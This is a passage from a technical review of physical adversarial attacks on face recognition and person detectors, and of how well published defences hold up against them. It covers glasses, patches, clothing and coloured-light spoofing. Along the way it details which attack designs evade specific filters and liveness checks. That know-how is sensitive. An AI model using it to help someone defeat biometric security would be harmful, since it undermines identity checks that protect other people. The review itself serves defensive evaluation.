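| Nine random blocks | 0% to 3.80% | 0% to 0.57% | 59.13% | 36.50% |

When the attacker had the weights, random blocks were the most robust because she couldn't know in advance where the cuts would be. Secrecy still made a much bigger difference than randomness.

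In this test, also fooling the detector barely weakened the attack on the recogniser. Impersonation glasses designed to fool ArcFace alone reached an average similarity of 0.3054 with the target, compared with 0.3033 for glasses designed to fool both ArcFace and the random-block detector.

An attacker without the weights can also do better by trying harder to fool the detector. When Xie and colleagues made that goal count 100 times as much in the attack, the share of glasses that got past one random-block detector rose from 0.57% to 9.13%.

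An attacker can get past a patch defence without knowing which one is in use. Most patch defences look for something that stands out, so Dutta and Zhang designed patches that don't, and these got past six defences, including Segment and Complete, Jujutsu and DIFFender. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector that uses a range of thresholds for suspicious influence instead of one, so the attacker has no single value to stay under. In tests that did not include faces, its detection accuracy was at least 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for image classification, whatever the number of patches.

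### The dispute over AmI

AmI runs each photograph through a face recogniser and a modified copy of it, then rejects the photograph if their answers differ. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, defeated it without exploiting how it works. He picked a wrong name at random, altered a photograph until the original recogniser was very confident of that name, and checked whether the modified copy agreed. If it didn't, he tried again. The attack took a median of 25 attempts and always succeeded eventually, so AmI caught 0% of the attacks. It also wrongly rejects 9.9% of clean photographs.

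*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* defends AmI in part. It tested AmI on 6,705 attacked images generated with Carlini's code and found the same 0% detection rate. But when the 60 in AmI's formula for turning up the feature neurons was changed to 5, AmI caught every attack it had missed. The feature neuron that rose from 8 to 9.7 in the earlier example would rise to about 13.2 with this setting, so the modified copy disagrees with the original more readily. The paper also objects that Carlini counted only photographs on which both versions of the recogniser made the same mistake.

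That objection is weak, because an attacker would also keep the photographs that work and discard the rest. The new setting isn't much of a defence either. The attacks were selected to get past AmI at 60, so catching them at 5 is little evidence that AmI would stop an attacker who knows the setting is 5 and starts again. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the new setting, and a copy that disagrees more readily may reject more honest users.

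The paper's more damaging finding is that AmI, at its published setting of 60, caught only 36% to 44% of simulated glasses and 19% to 40% of square patches. Tao and colleagues had reported 85% and 97% to 98%. Matching those figures required a different setting for each attack, between 8 and 19, which a real operator couldn't choose without knowing which attack was coming. The results also varied with the operating system.

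Carlini's digital attack changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, so it doesn't directly test AmI against glasses. It does show that a high detection rate can disappear under an attack designed without regard to the detector. He concludes that researchers should work out why an attack failed before crediting the defence.

### Re-testing diffusion purifiers

That advice matters a great deal for purifiers built on diffusion models, because standard attacks can fail on them for reasons largely unrelated to robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so BPDA works well when the attacker treats the filter as if it did nothing. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so the same assumption gives the attacker misleading gradients.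 Surviving this version of BPDA is therefore good evidence that a blurring filter is robust, but poor evidence that a diffusion purifier is.

Diffusion purifiers are also hard to evaluate because they add fresh random noise every time they run. Suppose a pattern designed against one draw of the noise works on one draw in ten, while a pattern designed to do well on average across many draws works on six in ten. A tester who tries only the first pattern would report 90% accuracy for a defence whose true accuracy under attack is at most 40%.

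*ADBM* (2024) reports that earlier informed tests of DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type, were insufficient. On 512 small photographs of objects, a stronger attack designed for diffusion purifiers reduced DiffPure's accuracy from more than 90% to 45.83% with one way of removing the noise and 41.21% with another. Adding more noise at the start made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that found the robustness gains from diffusion models over-estimated, and *Keep It Real* (2025) notes more generally that robustness is often overstated when defences don't undergo strong, tailored tests.

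These tests used faint changes across the whole image, not patches, so they don't establish how well DIFFender would do. Zheng and colleagues tested patch defences in person-detection systems, using attacks designed with knowledge of how the defences work. Segment and Complete was easy to defeat. DIFFender was affected less, which they attribute to its randomness, and PAD, another method that outlines patches, was hardly affected. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and DIFFender's resistance is harder to interpret because its randomness may also have weakened the attack. DIFFender's own figures against informed attackers, such as 88.3% on ImageNet, are best read as upper estimates.

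### A filter in front of a robust model

The clearest recent evidence on combining data-side and model-side defences comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on person detectors. They ran their blurring filter in front of a detector adversarially trained on faint whole-image changes, and measured how well each defence did against attackers with full knowledge of it. The table gives average precision.

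| Defence | Square patch | Whole-garment texture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 0.21 |
| Filter only | 58.78 | 15.86 |
| Adversarial training only | 55.46 | 29.08 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 88.00 | 70.08 |

The filter and the training each helped only moderately, but together they did far better, as Zhang and colleagues intended. On the texture, the filter raised the ordinary detector's score by about 16 points and the trained detector's by about 41. Pairing the filter with the trained detector also reduced the damage from attackers who knew the defence. Against the square patch, that knowledge lowered average precision from 83.75 to 58.78 for the filter alone, and from 93.21 to 88.00 for the combination.

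One of their attacks kept every pixel of the patch between about 41% and 59% of full brightness to stay under the filter's threshold. Such a patch looks almost uniformly grey but can differ a lot from the clothing it covers. This attack was the most effective against the filter alone, but the combination still scored 92.71. It also partly tests the gap in their theory, which doesn't rule out large areas of nearly flat colour, though patches in flat, strong colours remain untested.

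The benefit of adding a filter depends on the filter and the attack. Segment and Complete in front of the trained detector scored 55.46 against the square patch, the same as the trained detector alone. NAPGuard raised the score to 82.13 against the square patch, but it scored 27.57 against the garment texture, slightly less than training alone. Without adversarial training, local gradients smoothing scored 24.76 against the square patch, which is worse than no defence.

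These gains may shrink for faces, where blurring the wrong area does more harm. Adversarial training on faint whole-image changes also worked poorly against adversarial glasses in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A face system would probably need a recogniser trained on both patches and blanked-out faces, placed behind a filter like RADAP's.

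## Whether results on digital images carry over to printed and worn attacks

Most of the face results so far come from attack patterns added to photographs by computer. If those results carry over to real objects, RADAP's 91.39% accuracy against simulated glasses is a fair guide to how well it would work at a door controlled by face recognition. The usual argument that they carry over is good, but it depends on conditions that many of the tests don't meet.

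### Which defences have faced a real object

The table shows how researchers tested the main defences, and gives the tests on faces where they ran any. It includes one new method, *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which turns the camera to collect several views of a face before identifying it.

| Defence | Attack in the test | People or objects | Did the attacker know the defence? |
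|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | Simulated glasses and patches | 10 people | Yes |
| Arvinte and colleagues' training | Simulated glasses and patches | 27 people | Yes |
| AmI | Simulated glasses and patches | 100 images per attack | No |
| Random blocks | Simulated hats and glasses | 1,052 of each | In some tests |
| PIN | Simulated forehead sticker | 1,000 people | In some tests |
| DIFFender | Simulated patches and stickers | LFW photographs | In its ImageNet tests |
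| RADAP | Simulated attacks of five shapes | 100 people, and LFW pairs | In some tests |
| TaintRadar | Simulated glasses, then real ones | Three wearers | No |
| SentiNet | Printed patch, filmed | A banana | No |
| Embodied active defence | Glasses rendered in three dimensions | 100 pairs of faces | In some tests |
| Spectral filter and adversarial training | Simulated patches and clothing, then real clothing | Three actors in each of two places | Only in the simulated tests |

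TaintRadar is the only face defence in the table that was tested against glasses worn by real people, and the attack worked reliably for only two of the three wearers. None of the face defences was tested against worn glasses designed by someone who knew about the defence.

Researchers who study attacks use real objects much more often than those who study defences. A survey by Mingsi Wang and colleagues describes the usual laboratory method, in which researchers print the pattern, put it on a volunteer, photograph the volunteer with an ordinary camera or phone, and give the pictures to a face model or a commercial service. The survey cites 26 works for tests of this kind and four for tests on complete systems in uncontrolled conditions, such as unlocking a phone. The difficulty of making printed attacks clearly doesn't explain why defence studies use them less often.

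### The lower-bound argument

Tong Wu and colleagues, who designed DOA, call their simulated results "a lower bound on robustness to actual physical attacks". They give the usual reason for simulating attacks, that a pasted pattern faces fewer constraints than a printed one.

The argument can be made exact. Let x be the photograph that the camera would have taken without the adversarial object, and let A(x) be the set of all photographs that differ from x only where the object sits. Let c(x′) be 1 if the defended system gets photograph x′ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. If the real, attacked photograph belongs to A(x), then

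minimum of c(x′) over all x′ in A(x) ≤ c(real photograph)

Averaged over many photographs, accuracy under the worst simulated attack can't be higher than accuracy under a real one. Printing errors and creases inside the attacked region don't change this, because the worst case, like a certificate, already covers any pixel values there.

However, A(x) has to contain the real photograph, and some tests use a set too small to do so. RADAP's tests let each pixel change by at most 30% of the brightness range. If skin has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a black frame has 0.1, wearing the frame changes those pixels by 0.7. The simulated attacker couldn't make that change, so RADAP's accuracy in these tests isn't a lower bound on its accuracy against real frames. Photographs of glasses that have slipped down the nose also fall outside the set, because the glasses cover pixels that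 the simulation left unchanged.

For the lower bound to hold, the tester also has to find the worst pattern for each photograph. Suppose that some pattern would defeat the defence on 30 of 100 photographs, but the tester's search finds such a pattern for only 20. The tester would report 80% accuracy, but a real attack that succeeded on 25 photographs would reduce accuracy to 75%, below the supposed lower bound.

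It is easiest to attack the whole defended system in a digital test when the defence is the model itself, as with DOA. If there is a filter in front of the model and the attack ignores it, the tester has searched for the worst pattern against a different system, so the measured accuracy can't be treated as a lower bound on accuracy against printed or worn attacks.

The argument doesn't cover false alarms either. SentiNet raised far more false alarms on clean video of a banana than on clean face photographs from a dataset. The two tests used different models, so the camera may not explain the difference. But a detector tuned on dataset photographs could reject more honest users on images with motion blur and bad light, and testing it with simulated attacks would not reveal that.

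### A defence that turns the camera

Embodied active defence starts from the observation that people rarely judge a puzzling object from one angle. Glasses that fool a recogniser from the front may be less convincing from the side. The system works through a short loop:

1. An ArcFace recogniser with fixed weights turns the current view into an embedding.
2. A second network combines this embedding with those from earlier views and produces a revised embedding for the face.
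3. A small policy network decides how far to turn the camera horizontally and vertically.
4. The camera takes a new view and the loop repeats, up to four views in all.

This gives the system more evidence for its decision without repairing the image or changing the recogniser's weights, so it doesn't fit neatly on either the data side or the model side.

In theory, a well-trained policy picks the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer y:

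gain = H(y | earlier views) − H(y | earlier views and the new view)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the system gives "match" and "no match" equal probability, its entropy is 1 bit. If view A would raise the probability of one answer to 90%, the entropy would fall to 0.47, a gain of 0.53. If view B would raise it only to 60%, the entropy would be 0.97 and the gain 0.03, so the policy should choose A.

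Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that choosing the best next view at each step can send the camera back to angles it has already seen. Their method plans over up to 16 views and learns by trial and error, so training no longer needs a simulator that can calculate how a small camera turn would change the picture.

Both versions did well in the tests, which used three-dimensional faces reconstructed from celebrity photographs, with simulated glasses covering 8% of the image. The table gives the percentage of 100 impersonation attempts that succeeded. "Direct" means an attack that adjusts the pixels of the glasses for one view. Face3DAdv searches for a pattern that works from many angles, and considers only patterns that an image generator can produce.

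| Defence | Direct attack | Face3DAdv | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| DOA | 95.5 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 5.1 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 6.1 | 64.6 | 48.0 |
| PatchZero | 4.2 | 45.8 | 89.8 |
| Embodied active defence | 4.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Its 2025 successor | 2.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

Dodging was harder to stop. Informed attackers succeeded 22.1% of the time against the 2024 version and up to 14.4% against its successor. Accuracy on faces without an attack was 90.5% for the 2024 version, 89.0% for the successor and 88.9% for the recogniser alone.

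When the camera turned at random and the system pooled the views, direct attacks succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but Face3DAdv succeeded 76.8% of the time. Adding the network trained to combine views cut Face3DAdv's success rate to 30.8%, and adding the learned policy cut it to 11.3%. Protection against Face3DAdv therefore comes more from how the system uses the views than from having several of them.

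DOA's poor result is little evidence of how it performs at full strength, because Lingxuan Wu and colleagues used a much weaker form of the training. They optimised the rectangles for 10 steps of 2 brightness levels each, which can move a pixel only about 20 levels from where it started. The original DOA training used 30 steps of 8 levels or 50 of 4, with a pixel's total change limited to about 128.

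The defence is meant to move a real camera, but these face tests didn't use one. A generator built a model of each face from a single photograph and rendered it at 112 by 112 pixels. The rendered views had an average similarity of 0.58 to the original photograph, well above the matching threshold of about 0.2 but far from a perfect copy. The simulation also left out motion blur, changing light and the time a camera takes to turn. It did limit the camera's range, so the camera couldn't defeat the attack simply by turning until the glasses were out of sight.

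Results outside face recognition were more modest. In a driving simulator with adversarial patches on billboards, the 2024 version raised the detection score under attack from 30.6 to 39.4. The score without an attack was 46.6. On scanned everyday objects, informed attackers succeeded against the 2025 version 29.0% of the time.

### When a more restricted attack does better

The same table contains evidence against the lower-bound argument, at least as researchers often use it. Face3DAdv is more restricted than the direct attack because its pattern has to work from many angles. Against the undefended recogniser, those restrictions lowered the success rate from 100% to 89%, as the argument predicts. But against the filters they raised it, from 5.1% to 30.6% with local gradients smoothing and from 6.1% to 64.6% with Segment and Complete.

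The likely reason is that the filters detect particular signs of an attack. In these tests the researchers trained Segment and Complete on patches of random noise, and a pattern from an image generator doesn't look much like noise. Local gradients smoothing darkens areas full of sharp changes, which a smoother pattern may lack. Restrictions that make an attack more practical can also make it look more ordinary.

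An attack that took the Segment and Complete defence into account succeeded 48.0% of the time, less often than Face3DAdv, which did not. The informed attack wasn't the strongest available in RADAP's tests either.

DIFFender showed the same pattern on the scanned objects. Direct attacks succeeded against it 20.6% of the time, while attacks designed for varying views succeeded 54.7% of the time. Without a defence, direct attacks again succeeded more often, at 100% compared with 93.7%.

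Camera noise can also help an attacker. Kumar and Agarwal pasted ready-made patches onto photographs of objects, then added artificial noise to the whole image. Adding noise raised the patches' success rate from 46.1% to 77–78% against ResNet-18, a common classifier, and from 0.7% to 4–6% against ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. Noise changes pixels outside the patch, so these images don't belong to A(x), and a test without noise can't set a lower bound for them. The comparison didn't include images with noise but no patch, so it's unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from noise alone.

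Noise affected the trained patch detectors too, even on patches they had seen in training. One detector's average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.9%, but on one of the ten patches it fell from 97% to 83%, a weakness that the average alone would not reveal.

Blur could hide a pattern from a filter in a similar way. The spectral filter flags a small checkerboard with brightness values of 0.9 and 0.1. If the lens blurs those values to 0.55 and 0.45, the measured difference drops to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.17, and the filter leaves the area unchanged. The recogniser also receives the blurred pattern, so the attack may no longer work, depending on the pattern. An attacker who designs for blur will choose a pattern that still works when blurred.

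### Adversarial clothing on film

Zhang and colleagues, who built the spectral filter, tested it on videos of people wearing two adversarial garments, whose patterns were designed to hide the wearer from an ordinary person detector. One garment had a repeating pattern and the other a four-colour camouflage print. Each appeared in six videos, with three actors indoors and three outdoors, and the researchers took 32 evenly spaced frames from each video.

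The table compares these results with the same researchers' simulated tests, using average precision out of 100. Jedi is a filter that masks areas where pixel values are unusually disordered.

| Defence | Repeating pattern, simulated | Repeating pattern, worn | Camouflage, simulated | Camouflage, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 5.94 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 3.91 | 0.44 | 4.25 | 98.83 |
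| Segment and Complete | 0.25 | 60.80 | 0.67 | 5.94 |
| Jedi | 2.30 | 80.36 | 0.70 | 92.85 |
| Spectral filter | 15.86 | 85.94 | 4.71 | 18.95 |
| Adversarial training | 29.08 | 99.01 | 39.59 | 100.00 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 70.08 | 100.00 | 54.64 | 100.00 |

Nearly every defence did better against the worn clothes, as expected from the lower-bound argument. The exception in the table is local gradients smoothing, which scored slightly lower against the worn repeating pattern, but both of its scores were close to zero.

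However, the simulated attackers knew the defence, while the real clothes were made to fool a detector without one, so the comparison changes both the attacker's knowledge and the medium. The undefended detector gives some idea of the effect of printing and wearing alone, because there was no defence to know about. It scored 0.21 against the simulated repeating pattern and 0.23 against the real garment, so the pattern lost almost none of its effect when printed and worn. The camouflage lost a little. Most of the large improvements in the other rows probably come from the attacker not knowing the defence.

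Adversarial training scored 99% and 100% on the worn clothes because a pattern made for one detector often fails on another with different weights. These scores show that the two garments don't transfer to the trained detector, but not how it would handle clothes designed against it. In simulation, its scores against that kind of attack were 29 and 40. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, the 2025 study of printed shirts and trousers, reports the much less reassuring result that one set of clothes can defeat several defences.

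The videos also can't show whether the filter adds anything to adversarial training. Adding the filter raised the score from 99.01 to 100 on one garment, and the score on the other was already at the maximum without it. The simulated tests are more informative here because the attacks were strong enough to show a difference between the defences, and the filter made a large difference in those tests.

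When the filters were used alone, their results depended heavily on the garment. Local gradients smoothing almost completely defeated the camouflage but did nothing against the repeating pattern, while Segment and Complete did the reverse. Testing only one garment could therefore have made either filter look effective or ineffective. The spectral filter's low score on camouflage fits its design, since a print limited to four similar colours has weaker contrasts to detect.

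### Distance, angle and light

The result of a real test also depends on the camera's position. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this with printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and an envelope. They took about 305 photographs of each object from different positions, estimated the camera's position for each photograph, and made two simulated versions of it. One pasted the flat patch onto a picture of the scene, adjusting its shape for the angle. The other used AdvScene, which rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from photographs and fixes the patch to the object's surface.

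The table gives the percentage of images in which the patch made an undefended classifier give the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
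| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

In six of the eight rows, the real patch succeeded more often than the pasted one, by 2 to 16 percentage points, so a defender who tested only with pasted patches would have underestimated the attack from most positions. The pasted patch succeeded more often overall, which agrees with the view that simulation overestimates attacks, but nearly all of that excess comes from close-up views at an angle, where the real patch became much less effective and the pasted one didn't.

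This doesn't contradict the exact form of the lower-bound argument, which requires a search for the worst pattern in each photograph. Yuan and Zhang used the same fixed pattern throughout, pasted onto a reconstructed picture that may differ a little from the real scene. But pasting an existing patch is common practice, and the lower-bound argument doesn't apply to such tests, including Kumar and Agarwal's tests of their detectors.

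AdvScene's overall rate was within a percentage point of the real one, partly because errors in different rows cancelled out. Beyond three metres, it overstated the patch's success by about 15 to 17 points. With only seven objects, one unusual object could also dominate a row, which may be why the real patch did best at a steep angle between one and three metres.

Yuan and Zhang then used the method on 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, rendering 2,457 views of each. Targeted attacks worked best near the view for which the patch was designed and became much less effective as the camera moved away. Patches designed without expectation over transformation, which optimises over many viewing conditions, hardly worked from any position other than the one they were designed for. Most of the improvement from expectation over transformation came from including changes of angle,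 scale and position, and including only blur and noise had almost no effect.

These findings about attacks also affect how to read physical tests of defences. In close-up views at more than 45 degrees, the real patch fooled the undefended classifier 0.2% of the time, so even a defence that did nothing would look 99.8% robust there. Yuan and Zhang deal with a related problem by subtracting the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one. A physical test of a defence needs a similar comparison, with and without the defence, at each distance and angle. Otherwise, readers may mistake a weak patch for an effective defence.

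The evidence on light is thinner. Yuan and Zhang didn't vary it, and they list shadows, reflections and motion blur among the conditions they have yet to add. The clothing videos include an indoor and an outdoor setting, but the published scores combine them. Light could matter more for faces than for signs or shirts, because glossy frames reflect lamps and windows into a nearby camera. Glare might wash out part of an adversarial pattern or hide the features a detector uses to find it.

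## What changes in a working face recognition system

Most of the tests so far paired one recogniser with one defence. A passport gate or a banking app has several other components, and an attacker has to get past all of them with the same object. The system also serves thousands of honest people, and every check the operator adds will turn some of them away.

### Where each defence fits

The table follows a picture from the camera to the decision.

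| Stage | Defences that can act there | Side | What the operator has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Depth or infrared sensors, a camera that turns to collect more views | Neither | The hardware |
| Presentation attack detection | Trained detectors such as random blocks and UniFAD | Data | The picture |
| Face detection and cropping | Checks on the whole picture, before the crop discards the surroundings | Data | The picture |
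| Face crop | Purifiers such as PIN, DIFFender and RADAP's filter, and PatchCleanser's masks | Data | The recogniser's input |
| Recognition model | DOA, training on partly blanked-out faces | Model | The weights |
| Recognition model, while running | SentiNet, TaintRadar and AmI | Data | Read access to internal values |
| Comparison | Region-by-region comparison with the enrolled face | Data | The enrolled photograph |
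| Comparison | A stricter threshold | Neither | The threshold |
| Response | A passcode, a limit on tries, a guard | Neither | The operating rules |

An operator who has bought a closed product can often change only the camera, the checks before the recogniser and the response, which favours data-side defences regardless of laboratory results. The attack detector should receive the original picture, because a purifier that runs first may erase the pattern the detector needs.

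### Why adversarial glasses count as a presentation attack

Many systems already have a detector that checks that a live, undisguised person is in front of the camera. This is called presentation attack detection, anti-spoofing or liveness detection, and it usually targets printed photographs, videos replayed on a screen and masks.

The international standard for testing presentation attack detection is ISO/IEC 30107. As quoted by Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, it defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The definition depends on the person's purpose and doesn't specify the object. It covers someone who wears printed frames to pass as a colleague or to avoid recognition, but not someone who bought the same frames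 because she liked the colours, although the camera captures the same thing. Ibsen and colleagues discuss adversarial glasses among attacks with clothing and accessories. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, list them alongside 3D masks as presentation attack instruments, the objects that people use for such attacks.

The framework in ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks that take place at the capture device during the presentation, so it excludes an altered image file uploaded later. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also place their own attack outside the framework. They disturbed a phone's camera with radio signals while it filmed faces on a laptop screen, and genuine matches failed up to 100% of the time.

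Because the definitions overlap, an operator could extend an existing check to cover adversarial glasses, but the check may not already catch them. When someone wears printed frames, a detector that looks for paper texture or screen flicker finds real skin on most of the face. ISO/IEC cautions in the Czech edition of the standard, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), that a check designed to recognise an artificial body feature is unlikely to detect an altered one.

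Ibsen and colleagues show how poorly such checks handle an attack they weren't built for. They used 1,608 pictures of people wearing T-shirts printed with somebody else's face. In earlier work with these shirts, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks when the real face was hidden. The best general detector tested on the pictures had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, which they consider typical for attacks a detector hasn't been trained on.

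Their own check is much simpler. It runs a face detector and a person detector on the whole picture and compares how high up each detection is. A face at chest height indicates an attack. The check made no mistakes on this collection, but the collection had only 152 genuine presentations from 19 people, and the check assumes that one person is in view. It works because it uses the surroundings, which a defence that receives only the face crop cannot use.

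A detector's average score can also be misleading. ISO/IEC (2023) describes two systems tested on equal numbers of ten kinds of fake. The first detects every example of nine kinds and none of the tenth, while the second detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, at 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. ISO/IEC also warns that error rates from one set of fakes don't carry over to another, because nobody can list all the objects an attacker might present. Changing the pattern on a pair of glasses may be enough to make a new kind of fake.

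### One detector for many attacks

UniFAD is an attempt to detect more kinds of attack at once. In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb and Liu (2021) observed that detectors were nearly perfect within one category of attack but did badly across categories. They gathered 25 types of attack in three categories: adversarial changes, digital manipulation such as face swaps, and physical spoofs. The k-means algorithm groups similar types, and the network learns shared features within each group and separate features for unrelated groups, so that learning to spot a paper mask doesn't interfere with learning to spot a face swap.

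On 341,000 genuine and 448,000 attacked images, UniFAD detected 94.73% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of genuine images. It classified the category correctly 97.37% of the time, and an operator could use the category to choose a response. These figures are averages over 25 types, so the warning about averages applies to them.

More recent detectors build on large models that handle both images and text. *UniShield* (2026) criticises earlier unified detectors for treating the task only as labelling, which lets them rely on superficial cues. Its model was trained on knowledge about how different attacks look, then refined with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to give reasons along with its verdict. These reasons could help an officer decide whether to believe an alarm.

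However, "physical" in this line of work usually means printed photographs and video replays. *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024) introduced UniAttackData, a dataset with these 2 physical attacks and 12 digital ones for each of 1,800 people. Including every type of attack for each person is an improvement, since *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that earlier collections merged existing datasets, and a detector can then learn irrelevant differences between them. But a good score on UniAttackData is not evidence that a detector will catch someone wearing adversarial glasses.

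### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system sees 10,000 honest users and one attacker a day. Its detector catches every attacker and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / all alarms = 1 / (1 + 0.01·10,000) = 1/101, or about 1%

Honest people trigger the other 100 alarms. If an officer needs two minutes for each, she spends more than three hours a day on them and may be inclined to let the attacker through as well.

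Measured error rates give similar results. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a contest in which teams submitted detectors for a secret test. The table applies the error rates of UniFAD and of three contest entries from two teams to the same day.

| Detector | Honest users flagged | Chance of catching the attacker | Share of alarms that are real |
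|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 347 | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| BioLab, second entry | 1,698 | 99.8% | 0.06% |
| Team-Roma | 43 | 91.3% | 2.1% |
| UniFAD | 20 | 94.7% | 4.5% |

The contest used digital attacks and good-quality clean photographs like those for visas, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on images from a camera at a door. Team-Roma's detector was also weak against a kind of attack missing from the training data, a grid of black lines over the face. It gave an attacked image a higher suspicion score than a clean one only 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

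For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, which is difficult even to measure. Under the standard, testers should follow the Rule of 30, by which an error rate is reliable only after about 30 errors. At 0.01%, that takes about 300,000 honest presentations, whereas TaintRadar's false alarm rate came from 200 photographs.

False alarms are also spread unevenly across users. Ordinary glasses, with dark rims and reflections, look more like adversarial glasses than a bare face does, and a patterned cloth mask looks like a printed attack. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 users wear glasses and account for all 100 false alarms. Their false alarm rate is then 2.5%, and if their frames set off the detector, it will flag the same 100 people every morning. ISO/IEC notes that errors can be most frequent among people whose use of the device only just meets the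 vendor's instructions. Testers should therefore include people in everyday glasses, caps and masks, and report these users' error rates separately.

The value of an alarm also depends on whether the attacker wants to impersonate someone or to dodge recognition. The standard calls the first kind of attacker an impostor and the second a concealer. An impostor has to pass the attack detector, pass the quality check and match someone else's stored face, so a refusal for any reason defeats her. A concealer only has to avoid matching her own stored face. A watch-list system succeeds against her when it returns her identity, or at least when something it returns leads to an investigation that uncovers her.

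An alarm alone does not identify her. It still helps at a staffed desk, because staff can then ask her to try again or check her manually, which she wants to avoid. There is no second attempt with a camera over a station concourse. Guards would have to stop 101 people to find her, and she could be on a train by the time they reached the platform.

Tremoço and colleagues also ran a track for recognition under attack, which is what identifying a dodger requires. Attacks that put noise into small areas of the image succeeded against the winning system 40.6% of the time for dodging and 19.8% for impersonation. Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation against three of the four systems. The winner blurred each image before giving it to FaceNet. The one entry with adversarial training came last, but this is weak evidence about adversarial training because the entry had an equal error rate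 of 39% on clean images and could barely recognise anyone.

### Open-set systems and what the attacker knows

Defences for open-set recognition, which phones and border gates use, have the least evidence behind them. In that setting, RADAP's filter achieved a TAR between 73% and 98% against simulated glasses, but only when attackers did not account for the filter. Tong and colleagues simulated dodging attacks on undefended systems, both closed-set recognisers that had to tell 100 people apart and open-set recognisers that compared pairs of LFW photographs at a FAR of 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew nothing about the target system and had to design the attack on substitute models.

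| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 23 | 79 | 13 | 54 |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 5 | 56 | 1 | 13 |
| Patterned face mask | 26 | 67 | 30 | 62 |
| Faint change to the whole image | 40 | 26 | 83 | 55 |

The wearable attacks did much better against the open-set systems, and only the digital attack did worse. Dodging a closed-set recogniser requires a wrong identity to score highest, but in an open-set system the similarity only has to fall below the threshold. Covering the face may cause some of that fall. Tong and colleagues don't report how often plain frames or an unpatterned mask would also have worked, so these figures probably overstate what the patterns contribute.

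They also varied what the attacker knew. These are the success rates for simulated glasses against the closed-set recognisers.

| Network | Nothing known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23 | 28 | 70 | 99 |
| FaceNet | 13 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6 | 6 | 44 | 100 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9 | 12 | 44 | 99 |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3 | 3 | 26 | 98 |

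An attacker who knows the architecture can train a copy on other photographs and design the glasses to fool it. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a vendor much less if its product uses a well-known public network. The largest ArcFace network resisted these attacks best, but it too failed almost completely once the attacker knew everything about it.

Tong and colleagues also tested DOA on all five networks. Patterned masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of them. On FaceNet, DOA cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers. On VGGFace, it helped more against glasses and stickers than against masks. An operator can't assume that robust training will protect her network just because it protected another.

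A pattern that works for only one face has to be made for each wearer, but Tong and colleagues also looked for patterns that worked on 20 faces at once. These patterns still succeeded 56% to 91% of the time on masks, compared with 2% to 62% on glasses. Masks are a practical worry because one design could serve many people.

### Attacks without a patch to find

Patch defences are designed for attacks that occupy a limited region, which a filter can find or a robust model can ignore. But light, masks and paint can change most or all of the face.

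*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvColor, an attack on the anti-spoofing stage that uses coloured light. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim, which anti-spoofing would normally reject, and lights it with a colour that makes the detector classify it as a live face. The researchers' light source and tripod cost less than $38.

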